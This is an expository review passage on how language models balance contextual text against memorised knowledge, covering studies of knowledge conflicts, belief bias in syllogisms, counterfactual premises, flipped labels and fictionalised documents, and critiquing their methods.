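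For facts that change over time, changeability may predict whether a model follows a contrary text better than popularity does. *DynamicQA* is a set of questions that includes changing and disputed facts, and *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments on facts of this kind. The more changeable a fact was, the less a contrary text influenced the models' answers, and changeability was a better predictor than popularity. This is unfortunate because a document is most likely to be more up to date than the model on changeable facts.

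Jeripity Venkata looked for the same effect by counting edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, the database behind PopQA. The number of edits predicted nothing once the regression included popularity. But most of the questions were about facts that don't change, such as who directed a film, and the count covered edits to the whole entry, not just the fact in question. The two results are probably about different kinds of facts.

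### Telling the model which source to use

Instructions had by far the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's study. All five models followed the false sentence essentially every time when told to use only the document, but between 6% (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek) of the time when told to use their own knowledge. Gemini, which had followed the text in every other condition, dropped to 11.8%, so it was evidently able to set the text aside.

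Gemini's reported 11.8% seems to leave out 49 answers that matched neither the sentence nor the model's memory. The breakdown by popularity implies that Gemini followed the sentence on 6 of 100 questions, and 6 is 11.8% of 51. That would mean it gave its remembered answer on 45 of the 100 questions, not 88% of them. When all 100 questions are counted, the rate of following the sentence ranges from 5% to 63% across models. The effect of the instruction is just as large on this count, but it is better evidence that models can ignore a sentence than that they can recall the right answer while ignoring it.

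The commercial models also did much better here than GPT-5.2 when Sun and colleagues told it to disregard a plausible contrary passage. GPT-5.2 was an older model, but Sun's test was also harder. A single sentence is probably easier to ignore than a plausible passage, and Jeripity Venkata's prompt included an explicit warning about errors.

Sun and colleagues found that a conflict between text and memory did little harm on tasks that need hardly any factual knowledge, but a lot of harm on tasks that depend on it. They also point out that such conflicts can bias the many experiments in which one language model grades another's answers, because the grader may remember a different fact from the one in the reference text.

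### A wider test on 31 open models

Jeripity Venkata worked alone and used one main dataset, heavy on films and books, with one short sentence as the contrary text. The study never varied the quality of that text, so the claim that quality matters most for a lone document rests on the two older experiments. In *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller help fill this gap with tests on 31 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, they told the model "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked it for the capital of Poland. They used 47,299 such prompts about capitals and smaller sets on topics such as athletes and authors.

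There was good evidence that text quality matters. All 31 models became more likely to give the false answer when the bare sentence was replaced with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the false claim. The increase ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

Length alone doesn't explain this. Adding the same amount of unrelated prose about plant cells raised one Pythia model's rate of following the false sentence from 29% to 93%, but lowered the rate by 28 points in one Qwen3 model and by 39 points in one Ministral model. Repetition might explain more. Stating the false sentence twice brought every Pythia model's rate to between 85% and 97%, and a passage that elaborates on a claim is likely to repeat it.

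Some models may not be treating the sentence as a claim. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed it to "The capital of Poland is not London", the smallest Pythia model was about as likely to favor London as before, while the largest became 42 points less likely to. Most of the effect on the small model seems to have come from the mere presence of the word "London", much as the word "vegetables" swayed GPT-3 in the sentences about pets.

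The evidence on popularity is more mixed. In 17 of the 31 models, the remembered capital did clearly better for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. The effect vanished in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest either that these models were trained on so much text that they recall even obscure capitals well, or that the measure of word frequency doesn't match the training data.

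A simpler possibility is that the models gave remembered answers too rarely for popularity to make much difference. With the standard question, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0.0% of the time and Qwen3-32B gave it 2.1% of the time. In Jeripity Venkata's lone-sentence condition, most models likewise followed the text nearly every time, for famous and obscure facts alike. Llama was the only model with much room to vary, and its rate of following the text fell from 94.7% on the least popular questions to 72.0% on the most popular.

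So popularity probably matters with a lone document too, and near-total agreement with the text hides it. If so, the first two regimes look less like separate processes than like different points on one scale. (Inside the network, some attention heads favor the remembered answer and others the text, but Fouilhé and colleagues note earlier work in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the conflict.)

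The most surprising result is how much the wording of the prompt matters. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital in the standard question-and-answer format, but gave it 95.0% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". That phrase doesn't specify whether to rely on the text or on memory. Perhaps the model continues with common knowledge because "of course" usually introduces it. A test that used only one of these wordings would have suggested that the model always follows the text or that it almost never does.

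The swing may be smaller in an ordinary chatbot. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model raw text without the formatting that chat models expect, and they cut off written answers after ten tokens, which is too few for a reasoning model to reason. Jeripity Venkata gave five models their prompts as normal chat messages, so those results are a better guide to what users see, though they cover far fewer models and wordings.

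Model size and post-training also affect which source wins, but neither determines it. Larger models relied on memory more in both Fouilhé and colleagues' tests and Longpre and colleagues' 2021 experiment. In the 2021 experiment, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Part of the trend in the newer tests is due to small models having memorized less. GPT-2, for example, couldn't name any of the book authors even without a conflict. On average, post-training made Qwen3 models 13 percentage points less likely to give the remembered answer, while the instruction-trained versions of Ministral became 21 points more likely to give it.

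## Can a model judge an argument by its logic when the conclusion is unbelievable?

In a logic problem, a model should assume the premises, true or not, and judge only whether the conclusion follows. Recent models do this well on short arguments, especially if they reason before answering. Models that answer immediately often judge the argument by whether its conclusion is true.

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion would have to be true whenever its premises were. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, call a conclusion *plausible* if it is true in the real world. They illustrate the four combinations with *syllogisms*, which draw a conclusion from two premises about three categories:

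| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| Invalid | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

(The valid arguments assume that every category has at least one member. If there were no labradors, the first one wouldn't show that any dogs exist.)

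When a model rejects the argument for "some dogs are cats," a learned fact has overridden a rule of inference that the premises did not change.

Evans, Barston and Pollard reported in 1983 that people, too, often accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable, a tendency known as *belief bias*. The most influential explanation is that a fast, intuitive judgement competes with slower, deliberate reasoning. Researchers who study language models usually use the term *content effect* for any influence of a conclusion's believability on the judgement of whether it follows. Lampinen and colleagues ran the first large study of this effect in models, circulated in 2022 and published in a journal in 2024. They found it both in syllogisms and in the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule.

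### Measuring the content effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the effect by comparing a model's accuracy on arguments that differ in plausibility but not in validity:

CE = ½ [(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))]

A is the proportion of arguments the model classifies correctly. A score of 0 means plausibility makes no difference on average, and a score of 1 means it completely determines the answer.

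The dataset contains 1,280 syllogisms built from ten sets of related terms, with 30% kept for testing. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, had to reply with only "valid" or "invalid". On valid arguments, its accuracy was 100.00% when the conclusion was plausible and 60.92% when it was implausible, a gap of 39.08 percentage points. On invalid arguments, its accuracy was 98.04% when the conclusion was implausible and 67.50% when it was plausible, a gap of 30.54 points. The average gap is 34.81 points, which gives a score of 0.348.

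Qwen3-14B scored 0.213, but the score alone doesn't show that nearly all of this came from valid arguments. The model rejected 90.83% of invalid arguments for true conclusions, but it also rejected almost four in ten valid arguments for false ones.

Letting the models write out a chain of thought reduced the score to 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.014 (0.017 in the paper's appendix) for Qwen3-14B. Across all ten models, scores ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 without reasoning and from −0.006 to 0.147 with it. The only model that didn't improve, Qwen3-32B, already had the lowest score without it. Reasoning probably helps because, once a model has written that every canine is both a dog and a cat, "valid" is a much more natural continuation.

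Reasoning doesn't help this much on every kind of problem. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested short inferences about obligation and permission. Without chain-of-thought reasoning, GPT-4o got 94.0% right when the content fit common sense, 87.27% when it consisted of nonsense words, and 72.27% when it went against common sense, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". Adding chain of thought raised its overall accuracy only from 84.22% to 85.31%. Some of the errors may be the fault of the test. In one case, the premise was that you must look after your health, and GPT-4o rejected the conclusion that you "can choose to" do so because it reasonably took the phrase to mean that doing so was optional. Phi-4, a smaller model, showed the opposite content effect, doing better when the content went against common sense (88.0%)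 than when it fit (75.91%).

*DERELAB* (2026) studied a related bias, in which a model keeps an earlier belief despite new evidence against it. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, and extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3-32B.

### Validity and truth inside the network

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspected that models represent "valid" and "true" in similar ways. To check, they gave each model a second task, which was to classify single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" as true or false. They then worked through each layer of the network as follows:

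1. Record the internal vector at the last token before the model's answer.
2. Average the vectors for all the arguments the model called valid, and separately for all those it called invalid.
3. Subtract the "invalid" average from the "valid" average. The result is the validity direction.
4. Do the same with "true" and "false" to get the plausibility direction.

The model's answers determined the groups, whether or not they were correct. To test the directions, the researchers steered each answer toward its opposite, adding the validity vector if the model would have answered "invalid" and subtracting it if the model would have answered "valid". Steering changed almost no answers when applied in early layers and nearly all of them when applied in late layers.

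The researchers used *cosine similarity* to measure how closely two directions align. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the layers where steering worked well, the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions averaged between 0.53 and 0.64 for the two main models, according to the paper's figure (the lower end is 0.48 in the text). For comparison, they extracted directions from two unrelated tasks, telling harmful requests from harmless ones and telling broader categories from narrower ones. The validity direction's similarity to these was between −0.17 and 0.13. The category task used the same ten sets of terms as the syllogisms, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result.

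The two directions were also partly interchangeable. Adding the plausibility vector while a model judged an argument could turn "invalid" into "valid", and adding the validity vector while it judged a statement could turn "false" into "true". Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where adding the other task's vector flipped more than three quarters of the answers. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it flipped about half.

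This is good evidence that the two judgements share something, but what they share might not be specific to logic and truth. Calling an argument valid and calling a statement true are both ways of saying yes, whereas calling something harmless isn't. The vectors also come from just before the answer and work best in late layers, so they may partly track agreement in general. A control task, perhaps about spelling, with answers like "correct" and "incorrect" would help rule this out.

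### Does the similarity cause the bias?

Models whose directions were more similar also tended to have larger content effects. Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a regression to 57 combinations of model, prompt style and wording. A rise of 0.1 in similarity went with a rise of about 0.056 in the content effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.010 to 0.101.

That doesn't establish that the similarity causes the bias. The 57 points come from only ten models in three families, and some other property of a model could affect both measures. The steering experiments show that a large push along one direction can change the other judgement, but they don't show that reducing the similarity would reduce the bias.

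Some of the correlation may even arise because the directions were built from the models' own answers. A biased model labels arguments "valid" more often when their conclusions are plausible. On the test arguments, about 67% of those that Qwen2.5-32B labeled valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it labeled invalid. Subtracting one group's average from the other's therefore captures some plausibility along with validity, and more of it in more biased models.

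This can't explain most of the similarity, though, because chain of thought greatly reduced the bias without significantly changing the similarity. Whether a model reasons first also seems to matter more to the bias than how closely its directions line up. At the same level of similarity, the content effect was 0.188 higher without reasoning than with it. By the same regression, similarity would have to rise by about 0.34 to raise the content effect that much, which is more than the whole range of similarity for the two main models.

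Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias directly. They averaged a model's activations over the whole validity task, subtracted the average over the whole truth task, and added 1.5 times the difference while the model judged arguments without reasoning. In effect, this pushes the model toward its usual state when judging validity and away from its state when judging truth. Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but its accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%. It still got almost one argument in five wrong, and the errors were simply spread more evenly. Chain of thought did much better, with 94.60% accuracy. Qwen3-14B's content effect fell to 0.043, and the paper reports that its accuracy rose by ten points. (The new figure, 96.70%, is identical to its accuracy with chain of thought, so it may be a copying error.)

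Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that models mix up the two concepts because of their training text. Most valid arguments that people write down have true premises, so the text contains few valid arguments for absurd conclusions. Nobody has tested this on the training data, but it is plausible.

### SemEval-2026 Task 11

In early 2026, SemEval, a long-running series of competitions in language processing, held a contest to build systems that judge syllogisms without regard to plausibility. One training example has the premises "Not all canines are aquatic creatures known as fish" and "no fish belong to the class of mammals", and concludes that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. Other parts of the contest added irrelevant premises and eleven more languages.

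At least nine entries got a perfect score on the basic English task. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each argument with letters in place of the categories ("All B are A"), and an ordinary program then looked up the pattern in a table of valid forms. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also got a perfect score by looking up forms in a table. These systems avoid the content effect because the table lists only logical forms, so their scores are weak evidence of whether a language model can ignore content. Gemini's score of 98.43% when Muhamad and colleagues asked it directly is more relevant. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached 96.34% with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, by training it on arguments with placeholder terms.

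A small model without such training does worse. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026), a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 got 84.17% right by itself. Accuracy was 95.83% when the model only translated the arguments into formulas and a theorem prover judged them. It dropped to 79.22% when the model had to judge the formulas itself, so the hard part for this model was the logic, not the translation.

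The contest's measure of the content effect can give a high score to a system that ignores plausibility. It averages two accuracy gaps, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments, so a system that calls too many arguments invalid scores high. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026), a logic solver working from a language model's translations had a content effect of 26.28 percentage points. It got about 98% of invalid arguments right, but only 50.5% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 53.9% of those with unbelievable ones, because mistakes in translation usually break a valid argument. Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula gives about −0.02 for the same results, which is practically no effect.

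The test set was also small, with 191 arguments, or roughly 48 of each kind. Kartáč and colleagues calculated the content effect that an unbiased system would show by chance. If its accuracy is a on every kind of argument, and there are N arguments of each kind, the expected effect in percentage points is approximately:

E[CE] ≈ 200 √(a(1 − a) / πN)

For a system with 98% accuracy, chance variation comes to about 2.3 points. The ranking divided accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), so this variation would cut the system's final score to about 45 out of 100. Gemini's measured effect was 2.13 points, and an unbiased system with the same accuracy would be expected to show about 2.0 by chance. Kartáč and colleagues could distinguish the effect from chance for only four entries in the basic English task.

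Even the clearest example of bias in Gemini's answers is doubtful. Gemini accepted an argument from "No bikes are cars" and "All bikes are vehicles" to "Some vehicles are bikes". The contest labelled the argument invalid, and Muhamad and colleagues attribute Gemini's answer to the plausible conclusion. But Gemini was right by ordinary logic, because the conclusion follows from the second premise as long as bikes exist, and the contest's rules assumed that every category has members. Kartáč and colleagues describe an argument about birds with the same form, which the contest counted as invalid because it lacks the proper structure of a syllogism.

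So the best current models show little sign of belief bias on simple syllogisms. They also do well on *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, a Japanese test of syllogisms that conflict with people's beliefs. GPT-4o got around 80% right, while the newer GPT-5-mini got up to 99.7% and Qwen3-32B about 99%. Wording may now be a bigger problem than belief. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Immediate Inference* that even leading models make errors on elementary inferences because they handle negation and words like "all" and "some" inconsistently. The arguments in these tests are also very short, so success on them doesn't show that a model can follow a false premise through many steps.

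### When applying the rule is the mistake

Suppose you hear that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and then learn that she isn't in Sweden. A standard rule of logic (A or B; not B; therefore A) implies that she is in Stockholm. Most people wouldn't draw this conclusion, because Stockholm is in Sweden.

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2025), in *RULEBREAKERS*, generated 12,800 problems like this and paired each one with an ordinary problem. If Germany replaces Sweden in the example, the rule works. They based the expected answers on three psychology studies, with 28 to 80 participants each, in which people generally avoided conclusions they recognised as contradicting the premises.

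GPT-4o correctly accepted the conclusion in 100% of the ordinary problems, but correctly rejected it in only 15.06% of the others. The best of the seven models, Llama-3-8B, got both halves of a pair right 60.92% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Chan and colleagues had left out any city that a model couldn't place in its country, so the errors didn't come from gaps in what the models had learned about geography. The six open models also gave "yes" a lower probability, on average, when they wrongly accepted a conclusion than when they correctly accepted one, so what they had learned shifted the answer in the right direction, but often not far enough to change it.

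A logician could defend GPT-4o, because "Anne is in Stockholm" does follow from the two premises by their form. It still follows if we add the fact that Stockholm is in Sweden, because the premises then become contradictory, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. The question in some prompts was even whether the premises "entail" the conclusion, which sounds like a question about formal logic. But GPT-4o did slightly worse (13.91%) when Chan and colleagues told it to take its factual knowledge into account. It did better (31.92%) when they introduced the second premise with "as a matter of fact" and asked whether the conclusion was correct given common sense. So a misunderstanding about the kind of answer they wanted explains only part of the failure.

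Beliefs interfere with GPT-4o's judgments of syllogisms but not with its answers here, possibly because "some dogs are cats" is obviously false by itself, while Anne could easily be in Stockholm. Detecting the problem with Anne's location requires combining the conclusion with the second premise and a fact that the prompt never mentions, whereas belief bias requires only a reaction to the conclusion.

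Methods that make a model more logical can make this failure worse. After extra training on formal logic, the share of bad conclusions that Llama-3.1-8B rejected fell from 65.68% to 20.67%, while its accuracy on the ordinary problems rose only from 94.67% to 97.15%. GPT-3.5 rejected 90.88% of the bad conclusions when it answered directly, though it also rejected many good ones. With a system that translates problems into symbols for a solver, it rejected 32.56%. Replacing words with symbols worked well at SemEval because it discards what the words mean, but here a reader needs the meaning of "Stockholm" to see that something has gone wrong.

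## Can a premise or rule stated in the prompt replace one learned in training?

A prompt can state that Paris is in Italy, invert the rules of an optimisation problem, or declare an "opposite day" on which true and false are swapped. Models often accept such a change but then fail to follow it through. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer, a model has to set aside what it learned about the location of Paris, which they call *contextual override*. It also has to keep using facts the premise doesn't change, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, which they call *selective retrieval*.

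The right answer, "Italy", doesn't prove that a model has both abilities, because a model that just repeats the country in the premise would also get it right. If the premise is instead that New York is in Canada, the Eiffel Tower is still in France, so a model that repeats the country would get it wrong.

With some premises, it isn't clear what should stay the same. *Better Think Thrice* gives the example of supposing that 6 is prime and then asking whether it is divisible by 2. By the definition of a prime, it isn't, but then 2 × 3 can't equal 6, and it is hard to say how much more of arithmetic would have to change. A test is easier to interpret when the new rule has definite consequences.

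### Adding in base 9

Base 9 addition is a rule of this kind. In base 9, 7 + 5 = 13, because twelve is one nine and three ones. To add 27 and 35, you write down the 3, carry the 1 and get 63, whereas ordinary arithmetic gives 62. The procedure is the one children learn at school, except that you carry at nine instead of ten.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built eleven tests on this idea. Each changes only the task's background assumptions, not its input. Besides sums in other bases, the tests included chess with the knights and bishops swapped and a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. GPT-4 and three other models of the time did much worse under the changed rules. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

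The researchers also checked whether the models had understood each new rule by asking a much easier question. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one (30 follows 28). GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so most of its errors came from misapplying rules it had understood.

The models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so the models had probably seen far more of them in training. The new tasks may also have been harder, since base 11, for instance, needs an extra digit, but difficulty doesn't explain the pattern nearly as well. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10 but didn't close it for bases 9, 11 and 16.

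Still, the versions of a task that were easier for GPT-4 under the ordinary rules were also easier for it under the new ones, which suggests that it used some of the same skill in both cases and wasn't only reciting. These models are now more than three years old, and a current reasoning model would presumably add in base 9 without trouble.

### Flipped labels

A prompt can also convey a rule through examples. Suppose it contains film reviews, with the favourable ones all labelled "negative" and the unfavourable ones all labelled "positive", and ends with a new review for the model to label. To follow the examples, the model has to use both words to mean the opposite of what they usually mean.

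Wei and colleagues (2023) found in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* that small models ignored flipped labels, while large models could follow them. This is a little surprising, since a larger model may well have a stronger sense of what "negative" means. Training on instructions made models better at learning new labels from examples, but strengthened their reliance on words' usual meanings even more.

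A model that can follow flipped labels may not follow them as easily as normal ones. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested LLaMA and Falcon models with the largest number of examples it used for each task. When a model did better than chance with normal labels, it usually did significantly worse with flipped ones.

### When lava is safe

*Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, January 2026) found the opposite trend with model size. The study used *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game whose rules are blocks of text on the board. If the blocks read WALL IS STOP, walls are obstacles. If the player pushes the blocks until they read WALL IS YOU, the player controls the walls. *Semantic inertia* is the paper's term for a model's tendency to keep treating walls as obstacles, or lava as deadly, after the rules have changed.

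They presented 45 situations to nine models and compared the probabilities of two moves:

ΔP = P(move that fits the stated rule) − P(move that fits the usual meaning)

The researchers described the rules either in plain language or in something closer to computer code. The table gives the average scores of the smallest and largest models in each family. A negative score means the model favoured the usual meaning.

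| Model | Parameters | Plain language | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.155 | 0.018 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | −0.112 | 0.180 |
| Qwen | 0.6 billion | 0.484 | 0.098 |
| Qwen | 32 billion | 0.089 | 0.252 |
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | −0.098 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | −0.183 | 0.290 |

In plain language, the larger models followed the stated rule less than the smaller ones did, but in code they followed it more. Xu and colleagues conclude that ordinary words keep their usual associations and that code removes them.

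I would expect that to be part of the story.

That is plausible for the large models, but the scores of the small ones are hard to believe. To choose the right move, a model has to read a map made of letters and symbols and work out what the rule implies. It would be remarkable if a Pythia model with 160 million parameters could do this better than one with 12 billion. With only 45 situations, a small model that happens to favour certain directions could get a positive score without understanding the rule. The Qwen models also favoured the stated rule at every size, so in that family the rule's lead shrinks as models grow but does not reverse.

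The two results on size are compatible. The flipped-label prompts contain many examples, and a larger model may be better at picking up the pattern. In the game, one short sentence has to compete with everything the model has learned about lava, and a larger model has learned more.

Xu and colleagues also had models play whole levels. When asked directly for a list of moves, Gemini 3 Pro solved 62.22% of levels with ordinary rules and 13.33% of levels with rules that went against common sense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 57.78% to the same 13.33%. Both did better when they wrote a program to solve the level, but still solved only 31.11% of the levels with strange rules. Several other models solved so few ordinary levels that we can learn little from their scores on the strange ones. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, went from 8.89% to 2.22%. People's scores also fell, from 95.56% to 82.22%, so the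 strange levels may be somewhat harder for reasons unrelated to training text.

Contrary rules also take more reasoning. Claude's reasoning grew from about 1,240 tokens on an ordinary level to 3,310 on a strange one. Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, found something similar in logic problems when they sorted the sentences of models' written reasoning by function. Compared with reasoning under their intervention, FaR, normal reasoning contained much more text that expressed confusion, noted conflicts with existing knowledge or reconsidered the plan.

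Training can reduce the inertia. Xu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a program that simulates the current rules, and an ordinary search program then used the simulation to find a solution. About 600 training examples came in pairs with the same map but contradictory rules, so the model couldn't get both right by looking at the map alone. This system solved 75.56% of the strange levels, compared with 60.00% for a version given standard training. The pairing made much less difference on ordinary levels (93.33% against 88.89%). The training levels came from the same benchmark, though, so comparisons with untrained models favor the trained system.

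### Changing one link in a chain

In the game, the new rule applies directly to the next move. Yamin and colleagues tested premises whose consequences are a step or two further on. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 whether one event causes another, after a premise of one of four kinds:

- The premise agrees with what the model knows. Heavy rain causes flooding; does it damage infrastructure? Accuracy was between 90% and 100%.
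- The premise adds something new. Heavy rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables; does it improve his health? Accuracy was between 60% and 75%.
- The premise contradicts what the model knows. Heavy rain causes deserts to expand; does it help cacti grow? Accuracy was close to 50%, the score for guessing.
- The premise is irrelevant. Fatty food causes heart attacks; does heavy rain cause flooding? Accuracy was high, and nearly perfect for GPT-5.

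Further training of GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its accuracy on new information to about 90%, but it barely helped with contradictions.

The score of 50% probably understates the models' ability, since some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable. The premise that rain expands deserts doesn't settle the question about cacti, because a model could apply it and still answer that too much water rots the plants. The prompt for direct answers even invited models to extrapolate beyond the given context.

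A second experiment avoids this problem by using a made-up world. Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a random network of facts, each linking one entity to another, until the models could combine two facts to answer a question they hadn't seen. They then trained the models further on questions with a changed fact. The change affected the first step in a third of these questions, affected the second step in another third, and was irrelevant in the rest.

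The models quickly learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. This works when the change affects the second step, as with the Eiffel Tower in Italy, and fails when the premise is irrelevant, as with New York in Canada. The models never became good at ignoring irrelevant premises, although they had as many examples of those as of the other two kinds. The same models reached 100% when further training only taught them to write out their steps, so further training isn't harmful in itself. When the researchers mixed the altered questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100% on all three kinds. So a small transformer can learn when to apply a premise, but this ability is hard to add afterwards.

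The small models relied too much on the premise, while the commercial ones relied on it too little. Yamin and colleagues suggest that developers train commercial models to stick to the facts, but they didn't test this. It also doesn't fit very well with the results on lone documents, where commercial models accepted a false sentence nearly every time.

*Better Think Thrice* checks whether a model can undo a change as well as make it. The model answers a question, answers it again under an altered premise, then restores the original premise and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match. On a set of school mathematics problems, most models answered correctly more often than their first and third answers matched. The test is lenient because the model normally does all three steps in one piece of text, so it could copy its first answer.

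### What if smartphones had never caught on?

Many "what if" questions have no single right answer. For *The Illusion of What If* (August 2026), Wang, Du and colleagues collected 220 such questions on subjects from physics to the history of wars. One example is what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. A good answer might discuss slower growth of the mobile internet or different portable devices, so the researchers graded the explanation instead of the conclusion.

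GPT-5.4 broke each answer into claims and causal links. Half the score is the share of links that the text supports, and the other half comes from a list of requirements written for each question, such as staying with the premise and covering the main mechanisms. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. The lowest score was 51.99.

Wang and colleagues then examined the answers that scored below 60. In these, the models more often left gaps in the causal chain from a premise to its consequences than drifted away from the premise. Among GPT-5.5's low-scoring answers, 49.3% had causal gaps and 14.5% drifted. For the other models, between 59.9% and 70.3% had gaps and between 30.3% and 38.8% drifted.

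This result is limited evidence because the study has no matching questions about real events, and a model might leave out just as many links when it explains why smartphones did catch on. The grading also penalises answers for links they don't spell out, even if the model could have supplied them. The automatic grader's scores did correlate fairly closely with human judgements, at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human graders.

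### MemoReason

An experiment has to compare the same task with and without familiar facts to find out what they contribute. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) comes close to this comparison. It takes questions that need several steps, such as who founded the company that distributed a certain film, and replaces the whole chain of answers with fictional ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 59.08% to 50.86%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 34.96% to 24.77%. But a language model had rewritten the supporting passages, which may have made them harder to follow.

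In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) changed only the names, numbers and dates in existing texts. They took the introductions of 100 documents on famous subjects, mostly from Wikipedia, wrote 12 questions for each, and made ten fictitious versions of every document. A language model proposed new names, and the researchers checked that no such person or place existed. A program chose new numbers and dates under rules that kept the document coherent, so that events stayed in order and the dead and injured still added up to the total casualties.

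One fictitious document describes Velanthor, a country liberated in 1938 whose current system of government dates from 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two events, and the answer is 11. The document is evidently adapted from the article on France, where the dates are 1944 and 1958 and the answer is 14.

The questions fall into three groups. In the first, the answer changes with the names and numbers, as it does here, while in the second it stays the same. In the third, the document doesn't contain the answer, so the model should decline to give one. Some questions in each group require only finding a fact, and the others require arithmetic, reasoning about time or some other inference.

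All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions of the reasoning questions whose answers changed, with statistically significant drops of 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The 15.7% drop in the paper's abstract is for one model on one type of question. When the answer stayed the same, the results ranged from a drop of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models had a significant drop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best over all the questions, with 95.67% on the real documents and 92.30% on the fictitious ones, which means its error rate rose by more than three quarters.

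More reasoning didn't remove the gap between real and fictitious documents. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes out its reasoning, scored 15.00 points higher than the version that doesn't on the real documents, but only 12.62 points higher on the fictitious ones. With GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.10 points at the lowest reasoning effort and 4.36 at the highest.

### Why simple recall doesn't explain the gap

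Skipping the reasoning and recalling the real answer seems to explain few of the models' errors. Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1.0% to 3.2% of wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the real answer, depending on the model. On the Velanthor question, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9, which is neither 11 nor the real answer, 14.

By a rough estimate, recall could explain little of the drop in scores. Each document has three reasoning questions whose answers change, so 100 documents in ten versions make 3,000 attempts. Claude failed 325 of them, and its drop of 7.8 points corresponds to about 234 extra failures. Only about 2% of its wrong answers, six or seven, matched the real answer. Even if recall caused all of them, it would explain about 0.2 of the 7.8 points. The share that recall could explain is highest for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, where about 41 matching answers could account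 for 1.4 of 7.8 points.

The name Velanthor might not remind a model of France, so the researchers tested four models on documents that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. Still, only 1.95% to 3.22% of the wrong answers matched the real answer. This also counts against the idea that models fall back on memory whenever they misread the real documents. If they did, the same models should often have given the outdated answer once the dates had changed.

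Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Beyond Math*, seem to find a much larger role for recall. When they restricted models' use of verbatim memory on tests of story understanding, accuracy fell by up to 45.2%. But they did not change the facts in the story. Prompts that only steered the models toward relevant recall maintained performance.

Memory could still interfere during the reasoning. Suppose a document keeps the name of France but moves the liberation to 1938 and the new system of government to 1949. Asked how many years separated the two, a model that takes 1949 from the document and 1944 from memory will answer 5 instead of 11. Tighidet and colleagues' count of answers that match the real world would miss this mistake. Documents in which they replaced only some of the names and numbers provide weak evidence of such mixing. In six of the seven models tested this way, accuracy was lowest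 when between 50% and 80% were fictitious, and rose by 0.42 to 0.87 points when all of them were. Those differences are too small to rule out chance. Familiar names might also make a document easier to keep track of, though in the one model tested, OLMo-3-7B-Think, documents with more common names didn't show a larger gap.

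## Does putting the same problem in a story change the answer?

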